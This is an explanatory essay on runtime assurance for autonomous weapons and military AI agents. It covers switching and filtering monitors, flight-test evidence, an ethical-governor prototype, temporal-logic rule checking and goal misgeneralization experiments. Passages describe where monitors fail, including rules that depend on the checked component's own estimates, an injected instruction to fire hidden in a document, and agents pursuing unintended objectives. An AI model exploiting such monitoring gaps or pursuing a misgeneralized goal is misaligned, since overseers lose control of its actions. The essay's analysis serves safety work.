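An aircraft's movement is easier to check than its target labels. The aircraft measures its own position and speed many times a second, and engineers have good equations for how it responds to a command. A monitor can therefore predict that a manoeuvre would take the aircraft into a hillside or outside the marked area, and replace the command before it reaches the control surfaces. This is called runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verified component limits or replaces the commands of an unverified one.

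*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) advises against this method where a simple, fully testable controller would do the job, because the extra components can fail and give an attacker more targets. It recommends the method where safety matters and only a complex controller, such as a neural network, can do the job. The learned flight planner on the uncrewed aircraft fits that description.

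### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. An unverified controller, here the flight planner, flies the aircraft most of the time. A backup controller runs alongside it and is simple enough to verify. It might only turn the aircraft away from the boundary and fly in a circle. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state, and a switching rule determines which controller's commands take effect.

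The switching rule must trigger before the aircraft crosses the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. Simplex is safe if the backup can still recover from every state in which the switch may occur.

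One way to meet this condition is to test each command before passing it on. The monitor calculates where the command would leave the aircraft one step later. If the backup could still recover from there, the command goes through. Otherwise the monitor sends the backup's command. This works because the previous command passed the same test, so the aircraft is still in the safe set. The same argument applies at every step and doesn't depend on how the planner chose its commands, so engineers can retrain the planner without verifying the monitor again.

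Designers can work out the safe set before the flight and store it as a formula, which is quick to check but hard to find for a complicated aircraft. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the recovery during the flight and confirm that the path stays inside the area and ends somewhere safe. Simulation adapts better to new surroundings, but its errors tend to grow with the length of the simulated path.

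Designers must also decide when to return control to the planner. If the planner regains control as soon as the danger passes, control may switch repeatedly between the planner and the backup near the boundary, wearing out the actuators. A latched switch avoids this by keeping the backup in control until the aircraft meets a release condition, such as flying a set distance back inside the boundary.

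### How much room the aircraft needs

Suppose the aircraft is flying level at 50 metres a second, straight at the edge of the marked area, and the backup banks it to 45 degrees. The radius of a level turn is

R = v² / (g tan φ)

where v is the airspeed, g is 9.81 m/s² and φ is the bank angle. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the radius is 2,500/9.81, or about 255 metres. The aircraft gets 255 metres closer to the boundary before it is flying parallel to it. If the monitor takes half a second to respond, the aircraft covers another 25 metres, so the process has to start about 280 metres away. An aircraft also can't bank instantly. Taking one second to roll into the turn would add about 28 metres.

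Wind has a larger effect. With a 10 m/s wind blowing towards the boundary, an aircraft pointed parallel to the boundary would still drift over it. The aircraft has to turn through about 102 degrees before it stops getting closer, which takes nine seconds and 340 metres. It also travels 30 metres during the half-second delay, so the margin grows from 280 to 370 metres, not counting the time to roll.

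Uncertainty about the aircraft's position adds to the margin, so 15 metres of uncertainty raises it to 385 metres. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, the aircraft has to estimate its position from inertial sensors, and the error accumulates. If the error grew by one metre a second, for example, it would reach 300 metres after five minutes, which is more than the whole margin in still air.

The same wind can make the backup fail. A circle at 45 degrees of bank takes 32 seconds, and in that time a 10 m/s wind carries the aircraft 320 metres. A circle that is safe in still air would therefore drift out of the area after a few laps, unless the backup adjusts the bank to keep the circle in place over the ground.

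A fixed buffer of 370 metres along every edge of a square two kilometres wide would put 60% of the square off limits. Most of that loss is unnecessary, because an aircraft flying parallel to an edge needs much less room than one flying straight at it. A better rule varies the buffer with the aircraft's heading.

### Filtering a command instead of replacing it

A switch leaves the planner's command alone until the last safe moment and then replaces it entirely. A filter makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft safe, and usually starts earlier. It uses a barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

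dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, α(h) is large and h may fall quickly. Closer in, it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

For the aircraft in still air, let d be the distance to the boundary and ψ the angle through which it has turned away. At ψ = 0 it is heading straight for the boundary, and at 90 degrees it is flying parallel to it. Completing the tightest permitted turn takes R(1 − sin ψ) metres, which gives

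h = d − R(1 − sin ψ)

dh/dt = cos ψ (Rω − v)

where ω is the turn rate in radians a second. In the tightest turn, ω equals v/R and dh/dt is zero. A permitted command that satisfies the barrier condition therefore exists everywhere in the safe set. Without this property, the filter could reach a point where it had no safe command left to choose.

If the planner requests a turn rate ωᵣ, the filter solves

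minimise (ω − ωᵣ)² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

If α(h) = 0.2h, the filter allows an aircraft heading straight for the boundary to continue at 505 metres, where h is 250. At 380 metres, h is 125 and the filter requires a turn of at least 5.6 degrees a second, half the maximum. It would raise a request for 2 degrees a second to 5.6 and leave a request for 8 unchanged. With α(h) = h, the filter would not act until the aircraft was 305 metres from the boundary, and would then turn it more sharply.

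With one command and one boundary, the filter only has to raise the turn rate to a safe minimum. A real aircraft has several commands and several limits, so the filter finds the nearest safe combination by solving a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. Engineers can also require the barrier condition to hold for every wind up to a stated strength, but this requires a larger margin in h, and the guarantee does not hold in stronger wind.

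Filtering gives smoother flight, but it needs more computing power and a barrier function that may be difficult to find. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend a backup controller in case the optimisation has no solution. A further drawback for a weapon is that the planner stays in control. If the planner has learned to attack columns of vehicles, it will keep looking for them inside the boundary while the filter corrects its turns at the edge, whereas a latched switch at least interrupts the search.

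### Checking the backup during the flight

Simplex normally requires proof, before the flight, that the backup works from every state in which it might take over. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks during operation. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment.)

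At each step, the planner proposes one command and the backup controller adds further commands to bring the aircraft to safety. A decision module simulates the combined plan, which might be to fly straight for a second, then turn right and circle. If the whole path obeys the limits, and would keep obeying them if the last command continued forever, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan fails, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier. The aircraft therefore won't follow an unsafe path, such as one into a hillside, even if the backup controller proposes it.

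Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts only plans that really are safe. The second condition depends on an accurate model of the aircraft and its surroundings. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will do anything useful. If the module rejected every plan, the aircraft would stay safe but circle for the whole 40 minutes.

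In simulated tests of Black-Box Simplex, groups of F-16 fighters flew towards one another across a circle. Neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft supplied the avoidance turns. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet (53 metres) apart, well below the 500-foot threshold for a near-collision. When the decision module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In an easier case with four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of one another and fly straighter routes.

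With 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet. That half-foot margin is usable only in a simulation where the aircraft move exactly as the monitor's model predicts. The module also planned for all 15 aircraft together, and an enemy fighter would not follow its plan. Computing time could be a problem too. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so a single processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. At the strongest rate the networks recommend, an aircraft would turn only 22 degrees in those seven seconds, so a practical system would need to simulate the aircraft in parallel.

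### Choosing a safe fallback

All of these designs need a safe state to fall back on. A car can pull over and a multi-rotor drone can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving. For a group of fixed-wing aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest circles that don't intersect, which give a person time to intervene. A single aircraft can also circle, but only until its fuel runs low, and in a war a predictable circle may be within range of enemy guns. Circling may still be the right choice if the purpose is to protect people on the ground rather than the aircraft.

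Recovery manoeuvres can also conflict. If the aircraft is approaching a hill at the edge of the marked area, a straight climb would clear the hill but cross the boundary, while a level turn would stay inside the area but hit the hill. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for runtime assurance on uncrewed aircraft, originally followed the Simplex design, and a second version also allows filters. Its architecture has several recovery functions, one for each danger, but still needs a rule for choosing between them.

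One modular system, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. To clear a hill, it might briefly cross a boundary that the aircraft is meant to stay within. That seems reasonable for a survey drone, but an armed aircraft's boundary may be a national border, and crossing it may do more harm than losing an uncrewed aircraft. The order of priorities is therefore partly a military and legal decision, and engineers shouldn't simply copy it from civil aviation. An integrated system that considers every limit at once might find a climbing turn that avoids both the hill and the boundary, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

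### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The strongest operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16s in 2014. Here the unverified controller is the human pilot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system profiles the terrain ahead and constantly calculates a recovery path. If that path would meet the terrain, Auto GCAS takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

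In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly nine g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. A warning alone would have failed because the pilot couldn't hear it, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

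The developers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, their second that it not interfere with the pilot, and only their third that it prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers during development that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study to find out what counts as interference, pilots dived at the ground and started a recovery when they became uncomfortable. The resulting limit was 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground, or about 310 metres of flight at 400 knots.

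The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots rescued. Both pages are undated, so the higher figures may be more recent. According to DefenceTalk, the Air Force had expected before the system entered service that it would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the fleet's remaining life. By either count, it has already saved more people than expected.

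This is a good record, but calculating a detection rate would also require the number of crashes the system should have prevented and didn't. AFRL's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the accidents in which an F-16 flies into the ground is a claim about its capability, not a count of crashes prevented in service.

Several features of the problem favour Auto GCAS. Terrain doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always harmless. But according to AFRL, the system relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain database. An enemy can jam satellite navigation. The developers could also make the system disengage when a supporting subsystem fails, because the pilot can still fly the aircraft. On an uncrewed weapon, a monitor that disengages leaves the unverified controller in sole control.

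### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The US Air Force has flown learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports several flights in December 2022 by software that had previously flown only simulated dogfights. An AI agent flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours in that period, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). The test team told ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, that they had no major problems but some results differed from the simulations. These differences matter for runtime assurance because the monitor's predictions also depend on a model.

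Later tests gave the software more to do. In a 2026 campaign called HAVE HEAT, the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts of an airborne target over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*. The agent used live data from an infrared sensor. It also locked onto the targets itself, which human operators had done in earlier simulated dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. A separate series tested a learned missile-evasion agent on more than 100 test points, Army Recognition reports.

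The X-62A's own runtime assurance confines experiments to a restricted range of speeds, angles and loads. If the software exceeds a limit, a safety trip disconnects it and returns control to a pilot on board. The tests show that learned controllers can fly a fighter inside such protection. They provide little evidence of how well the protection works, because a count of intercepts doesn't show how often the safety trip or the pilot had to intervene, or whether any interventions were unnecessary.

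*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes the protection in more detail for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a crewed leader, and a barrier filter would keep the aircraft at a safe distance and inside a boundary. The aircraft's safety trips would add another layer of protection, and a safety pilot would be the last.

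The study lists six hazards. The filter's two tasks address two of them, flying too close to other aircraft and leaving the permitted airspace. The other four are losing control, manoeuvring too violently, losing the test data and failing to carry out the planned operations. The study also lists 14 scenarios that could lead to these hazards, including loss of satellite navigation, loss of communications and a malicious actor taking control.

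Before the system passes a boundary entered during the flight to the filter, it has to check that the uncrewed aircraft still has room to turn. If a commander shrinks the marked area so that its edge is 150 metres ahead, the aircraft is already outside the safe set and would cross the line even with the filter working properly.

Other parts of the study depend on conditions and safeguards that an operational weapon would mostly lack. The study assumes daylight, good weather, two aircraft flying planned manoeuvres and no adversary. It also assumes that the pilots or ground crew would notice any departure from these conditions, and that the pilots would then end the test. If the filter fails, control passes to the safety pilot. Even a flawless Have Leash test would therefore be weak evidence about an operational weapon's safety in combat.

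### What an airworthiness case would cover

A military aircraft also needs certification. The US criteria in MIL-HDBK-516C assume that engineers can verify the control software directly, which is impractical for a complex neural network. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking et al., 2023) examines sections 14 and 15 of the handbook for a network protected by a barrier filter, and identifies two criteria that need a different kind of argument.

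Criterion 15.2.3 calls for a plan to verify every function of the system. The paper argues that engineers can meet it by verifying that the filter passes only safe commands, whatever commands the network outputs. They would have to show that the aircraft model is accurate, the assumed disturbances are realistic, and the barrier functions are correct. They would also have to show that some command can always satisfy all the barrier functions at once, which is the same problem as in the example of the hill and the boundary.

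Criterion 14.3.3 concerns the software's contribution to hazards. Rowanhill and colleagues claim only partial success in meeting it, because their argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints rule out. A certificate based on a boundary and a minimum altitude would therefore be no evidence that the aircraft attacks the right vehicles. The paper proposes a method of compliance and doesn't report a certification, but the limitation would apply to any aircraft certified this way.

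### Where the method stops for weapons

Runtime assurance should transfer well to the parts of a weapon's behaviour that engineers can model. An armed aircraft has the same turning radius as an unarmed one, so limits on position, altitude, speed and load can use the same equations. The margins have to be larger, because an enemy may jam the aircraft's navigation or damage a wing, and either would make the monitor's model wrong. If the monitor and the planner use the same false position, they will fail together (a later section covers shared failures).

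The barrier function for the boundary uses distance and heading, which the aircraft can measure, but one that checks whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher would have to use the classifier's label, which may be wrong. In the first section's example of the mislabelled grain truck, the filter would still guide the aircraft safely and smoothly to the truck.

The other difficulty is diverting a missile close to impact. Suppose it is flying at 250 metres a second and the monitor again takes half a second to respond. To miss the target by 50 metres, a missile one kilometre away needs a sideways acceleration of about 0.8 g. At 500 metres it needs 4.5 g, and at 250 metres about 41 g. Even a successful diversion could put the warhead into a house. Disarming the warhead may reduce the harm, but the missile would still hit something at high speed.

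Black-Box Simplex would let the missile continue only while it had a checked plan for diverting safely. But every attack passes a point after which no such plan exists, so a monitor that applied the rule strictly would prevent every attack. The guarantee therefore has to end at that point, and any check on the target has to finish before it. For the uncrewed aircraft, that point is when it releases its weapon. Until then it has a good fallback, which is to hold fire and fly on.

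Holding fire isn't always safe, though. If Phalanx, the ship's gun from the first section, holds fire because its monitor can't reliably identify an approaching missile, the missile may hit the ship. But holding fire is the only acceptable action if the object is an airliner, so the monitor can't choose the right fallback without identifying the object.

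## Can targeting rules be checked while the weapon operates?

The filter in the previous section would keep the uncrewed aircraft inside its marked area but would not stop it from attacking a grain truck there. A commander also gives instructions about the attack itself, such as which vehicles the aircraft may hit and how close to a hospital it may release a weapon. Some of these come from the laws of war, and others from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire. Software can check these instructions during the flight if someone writes them precisely enough and the sensors supply the facts needed to apply them.

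### The ethical governor

A team led by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a prototype of such a check in the late 2000s. The prototype, called the ethical governor, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It stores each rule as a record with a logical condition, a plain-language explanation for the operator, and a flag that switches the rule on or off for a mission. One prohibition has the condition "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark". Obligations have the same format, and one requires the aircraft to engage enemy convoys.

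When the controller proposes an attack, the governor first checks the confidence of the identification against a threshold set before the mission. It then checks that every active prohibition is false and that at least one obligation is true, so the absence of a prohibition is not enough to permit an attack. If any check fails, the governor blocks the attack and reports the rule responsible, so that the operator or the planning software can look for another option.

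An attack that passes these checks must also pass a proportionality test. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and searches for the release position that would do the least harm without breaking a prohibition. It then checks that harm against the limit for the target's military necessity, which people have rated from 1 to 5 in a table. A rating of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows a low level, and only 5 allows a high level. If the harm is too great, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon.

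The team demonstrated the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral inside an approved kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy with a rating of 2 stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release position for a bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack.

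That result depended on the order of the search. The governor would have evaluated a Hellfire missile only if no release position for the bomb was acceptable, though the missile might well have spared the taxi. In the simulator's invented figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy and endangered civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while the Hellfire had a 20% chance and endangered them only within 20 feet.

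In both scenarios the simulated aircraft had already identified its target correctly, so the demonstration tested the governor's logic but not its perception. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls the work "baby-steps" and says it is far from ready for use in the field. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers who submit such a project get "little or no feedback" from the Department of Defense, and that he did not know whether the department meant to use the design.

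### The dispute over proportionality

The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, divides this test into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose a weapon and an aim point that reduce the harm, and the US military already has software for that. The hard problem is whether to attack at all. He writes that such software might reduce the deaths to 50 in an attack near a school with 200 children, but it could not establish whether the target justified killing 50 children.

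Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) says that whether a strike is proportionate can change from minute to minute. An aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city would have to allow for cars coming and going, and perhaps a school bus. The military value of killing that leader may also rise or fall as the war goes on.

The governor solves the easy problem in flight but relies on ratings that people assigned earlier for the hard one. Leaving that judgement to a commander, who remains responsible for it, seems reasonable for a fixed target and a 40-minute flight. It is harder to defend for a long patrol, where the rating may be out of date by the time the aircraft finds the target. The taxi case also shows that programmers make value judgements too, here by ranking weapons by effectiveness first.

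Arkin's general reply to critics is that robots should be judged against human conduct, which he calls dismal, rather than against perfection. Robots need not protect themselves, so they can hold fire when an identification is doubtful. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier to machines that follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he expects them only in narrow situations and "not soon and not easily". The simulations did not test this comparison, because they included no human shooters and no mistaken identifications.

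*Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a child pointing a gun. Shooting the child might be lawful, in which case a rule checker would not block it, but a soldier might think of his own children and look for an alternative.

### Writing a rule that software can check

The governor's prohibitions describe a single moment, but many military rules cover a period. Runtime verification is the checking of a running system against a rule written in formal logic, and temporal logic is the usual choice because it adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The rule "stay at least 500 metres from a protected site until the engagement ends" becomes

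(d ≥ 500) U e

where d is the measured distance in metres, U means "until", and e becomes true when the engagement ends.

A monitor can evaluate this formula as true or false at each reading, or calculate how far the aircraft is from breaking it. The margin of a single comparison is the difference between its two sides, here d − 500. Joining two conditions with "and" takes the smaller of their margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. For this rule, with the engagement ending at time T, the margin is

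ρ = min (dₜ − 500) over all readings before T

If the readings are 800, 620 and 540 metres, the margins are 300, 120 and 40 metres, so the margin for the engagement is 40 metres. A negative margin would mean the aircraft had broken the rule.

A position error of 60 metres is larger than that margin, so the aircraft may really have been 480 metres from the site. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 metres, the chance that the true value of the third distance was below 500 metres is about 9%. To reduce that chance to 1%, engineers would need a margin of 70 metres, so they would set the monitor's limit at 570 metres. Map errors also matter, since the distance depends on where the site is.

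The interval between readings matters too. At 50 metres a second, an aircraft flying straight at the site covers the remaining 40 metres in 0.8 seconds. If the readings come every four seconds, the next one will be 340 metres, and the monitor will report the violation when the aircraft is already 160 metres inside the limit. Preventing the violation requires a mechanism that acts earlier, such as the barrier filter from the previous section.

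While the engagement continues, the monitor can report a violation but cannot yet confirm compliance, because the margin may still shrink. The standard "until" operator also requires the engagement to end. If the message announcing the end never arrives, the rule is never satisfied, even if the aircraft kept its distance throughout. Engineers can avoid this by using a weaker form of "until" that lets the first condition hold indefinitely.

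A monitor must scale margins in different units before it can combine them. If an aircraft is 40 metres from the protected area and three minutes from its time limit, neither margin is obviously smaller. One solution is to divide each margin by a typical error, but the choice of scale then affects which problem the monitor reports first.

### R2U2 on a simulated runway

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) is a working monitor of this kind. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes its use at NASA's Ames Research Center on a simulated aircraft that uses a neural network to taxi. The network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. R2U2 receives these estimates once a second, along with signals such as speed, image brightness and the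 time.

One of its rules is

¬□₁₀ₛ (c > θ ∧ h > 0)

where c is the distance to the right of the centreline, θ is a limit, h is positive when the aircraft points to the right, and □₁₀ₛ means "throughout ten seconds". The aircraft may be far to the right and pointing further right for a moment, but not for more than ten seconds in a row. A single reading with the nose pointing left restarts the count. He and Schumann tolerate short violations in most of their rules because there would otherwise be too many false alarms.

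Many of the limits came from running the simulator under varied conditions. The network had been trained only on images taken at 9 a.m., and it effectively stopped working in the afternoon, when the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway. One rule therefore restricts its use to between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. When dirt covers certain parts of the lens, another rule switches to a second network that performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt. If neither network is good enough, a verified backup takes over. A further rule limits how often the system may switch.

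The checks need very little computing power compared with the network and can run on a separate chip, so R2U2 is practical even for a small weapon. The paper measures how well the aircraft taxied under each condition, but not how many violations the monitor missed or how many false alarms it raised.

It also contains a rule that depends on the component it is meant to check. The ten-second rule uses the network's own estimate of position, so it raises no alarm if the network wrongly places a drifting aircraft on the centreline. Other rules use speed from a navigation system, but He and Schumann treat those measurements as unverified too, and none of the signals contains the true position.

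### Which rules can be checked?

Whether a monitor can check a targeting rule depends mostly on where its facts come from. The logic is rarely the difficult part.

| Rule | What the check needs | How the check can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the area | Position and a map | Jamming, map errors |
| Stop after 40 minutes | A clock | Very little |
| Make at most two attacks | A counter | A lost link between aircraft |
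| Attack only launchers | The classifier's label | Decoys, captured launchers, unfamiliar scenes |
| Hold fire near civilians | Detection of every person and a judgement of who is a civilian | People under cover, fighters without uniforms |
| Keep harm proportionate | Expected harm and the value of the target | No agreed way to compare them |

Limits on area, time and number of attacks are the easiest to check, and engineers can test the monitor against known positions and times. Counting attacks is harder when several aircraft share a limit. If four aircraft share a limit of two attacks and an enemy jams the link between them, each could make two attacks without knowing about the others, for a total of eight. Allotting one attack each to two of the aircraft before take-off prevents this, but an attack goes unused if either aircraft finds no target.

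A weapon can check a rule about a class of targets only as well as it can recognise that class. Sharkey describes the Israeli Harpy, a loitering weapon that detects radar signals, compares them with a database of friendly ones, and dives on the sources of the rest. The Harpy can check fairly directly whether a signal matches the database, but it cannot check whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft station or stands on the roof of a school. A rule about radar signals is therefore a poor substitute for a rule about lawful targets.

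Rules about civilians are even harder to check, because they require that no civilians are present. A monitor can confirm that the aircraft has detected no civilians, but people may be inside the building next to the launcher. A weapon may also detect people without recognising that they are civilians. Human Rights Watch imagines a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A weapon might detect one person running towards it and two armed individuals.

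Sharkey points out that the law defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer little to put into code. Image recognition has improved greatly since he wrote in 2012, so his doubts about sensors are now dated. His objection to the definition still holds, particularly where fighters wear no uniform.

DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) set out to measure differences like these. It planned benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to carry it out. Such scores might help a commander decide which tasks to give a weapon, but they would not provide any check during the flight.

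### Correct logic with wrong facts

A rule engine without bugs can still permit an unlawful attack. The governor prohibits an attack near a hospital only if another component reports that the target is near one. If the map omits the hospital, that report never arrives, the prohibition evaluates to false, and the attack goes ahead. Sharkey objects that the governor relies entirely on information from systems that others have yet to develop. Arkin lists target discrimination among the "profound technological challenges" still to solve, so both accept that the governor depends on perception, but they disagree about whether perception will ever be good enough.

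Suppose a weapon uses the detector from the German Aerospace Center's drone test and has the rule "do not fire if a person is within 100 metres", and one bystander is near the launcher. Based on the test results, the detector would miss that person on a single look 13% of the time inside its declared conditions, and 49% of the time in the mix of conditions across all the test flights. When the detector missed the person, the rule engine would permit the attack even though its logic was correct.

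Better rules can reduce the effect of brief errors. The uncrewed aircraft might have the rule

release → H₃(launcher) ∧ H₁₀(no person within 100 m)

where H₃ means "at every reading in the past three seconds" and H₁₀ does the same for ten. A momentary "launcher" label is then not enough to permit an attack, while a single sighting of a person blocks it for ten seconds. Ignoring short violations, as R2U2 does on the runway, would be dangerous here, because a person may be visible in a doorway for only a second.

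Engineers can also let each fact be true, false or unknown, and block release when a fact is unknown. This handles a dead camera or a missing section of map. It does not catch the mislabelled grain truck, because the classifier may label it a launcher at every reading for the whole three seconds. Detecting that error requires monitoring the perception system itself.

### Checking an agent's tool calls

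For AI agents, the action to check is often a command to other software. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to apply executable constraints to such agents. These are rules that software checks before a high-consequence action takes effect.

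Targeting rules can be written in a constraint language and checked at the point where the model's output becomes a tool call. For example, if a rule requires a commander's authorisation for every order to fire, the checker blocks any such order that lacks it. Another approach is to verify a policy formally before deployment, so that each check during operation is only a quick comparison. In both approaches, the check doesn't depend on why the model proposed the action, which is the main advantage of runtime assurance. If an enemy hid an instruction to fire in a document the agent reads, the order would still need authorisation.

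A third method, the behavioural contract, sets a minimum probability that the agent will comply with a rule, which allows for some violations. If the minimum is 99% per run, an agent that runs 100 times a day could still break the rule about once a day. That rate may be tolerable for a rule about formatting reports, but hardly for one about orders to fire.

In an example from Richard and colleagues, an agent proposes to move two units. One is a maintenance unit changing support areas. The other protects the main attacking force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before its attack. A tool-call rule that only checks whether the agent may reassign units would allow both moves. A more specific rule could forbid moving a protecting unit shortly before an attack, but someone would have to think of it in advance, and the agent's data would have to identify the protecting unit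 correctly.

Some agents also gain tools or subagents after certification. A list of forbidden tools would let a new one through, whereas a list of permitted tools would block it until someone had reviewed it. The permitted list seems clearly better for a weapon, although it gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

A more basic limit, according to Richard and colleagues, is that a mission goal in ordinary language, such as "support the eastern brigade", is less specific than a property engineers can prove. They therefore recommend these methods for the outer limits of an agent's behaviour, such as "never issue a fire order without authorisation". They also note that constraint checkers have been tested in a narrow range of operating conditions, and that findings from agents in other fields have not been tested in command and control. Even a perfect checker would not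 stop an agent from misunderstanding what supporting the brigade meant and acting on that misunderstanding through permitted calls.

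## Can behaviour reveal which objective a system pursues?

A system can obey every rule in the previous section and still pursue the wrong objective. Instruments can measure an aircraft's speed and position but not its objective, so an observer has to infer the objective from the aircraft's choices. Most choices are consistent with more than one objective.

Suppose the uncrewed aircraft also carries an infrared camera. Every launcher in its training had a warm engine, and no other vehicle gave off the same pattern of heat. "Engage launchers" and "engage anything with this heat signature" then call for the same action in every training mission. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two objectives once an observer has seen some behaviour, D:

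P(launcher | D) / P(heat | D) = [P(D | launcher) / P(D | heat)] × [P(launcher) / P(heat)]

If both objectives predict the same behaviour, the first fraction on the right equals 1 and the odds do not change. Even ten thousand flawless missions of this kind would not help determine which objective the system pursues.

Observing a system changes the odds between two possible objectives only when they would lead to different behaviour. For an aircraft that may be pursuing either launchers or heat, one such case is a launcher that has stood all night with its engine off. If the aircraft would attack it 90% of the time when pursuing launchers and 10% of the time when pursuing heat, then flying past changes even odds to 9 to 1 in favour of heat. Flying past a second cold launcher changes them to 81 to 1, provided the two outcomes are independent given the objective.

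The observer could still be wrong, because the classifier may fail to recognise cold launchers. Where the classifier and the decision stage are separate, the flight log can help locate the fault. If the classifier's label was "launcher" and no rule forbade the attack, the fault is in the decision stage. A single network that turns images directly into steering commands produces no label to check.

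### The first experiments

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiments in which a system stayed skilled while pursuing the wrong objective. The researchers trained agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

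Success rates can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent blind to the coin got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay on its route. The standard agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. An observer would need roughly 1,500 random levels to distinguish the two rates reliably. A single well-chosen level is more informative, such as one in which the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

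Langosco and colleagues tested which objective their agent was pursuing instead of the intended one. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" had predicted the same behaviour, so they made the wall permeable. The agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were useless.

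In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) broadened the definition beyond reinforcement learning. They count a system as capable of the intended task if a little further tuning would make it perform that task well under the new conditions. Engineers could try this on the ground, but a monitor can't retrain an aircraft in flight to diagnose a failure.

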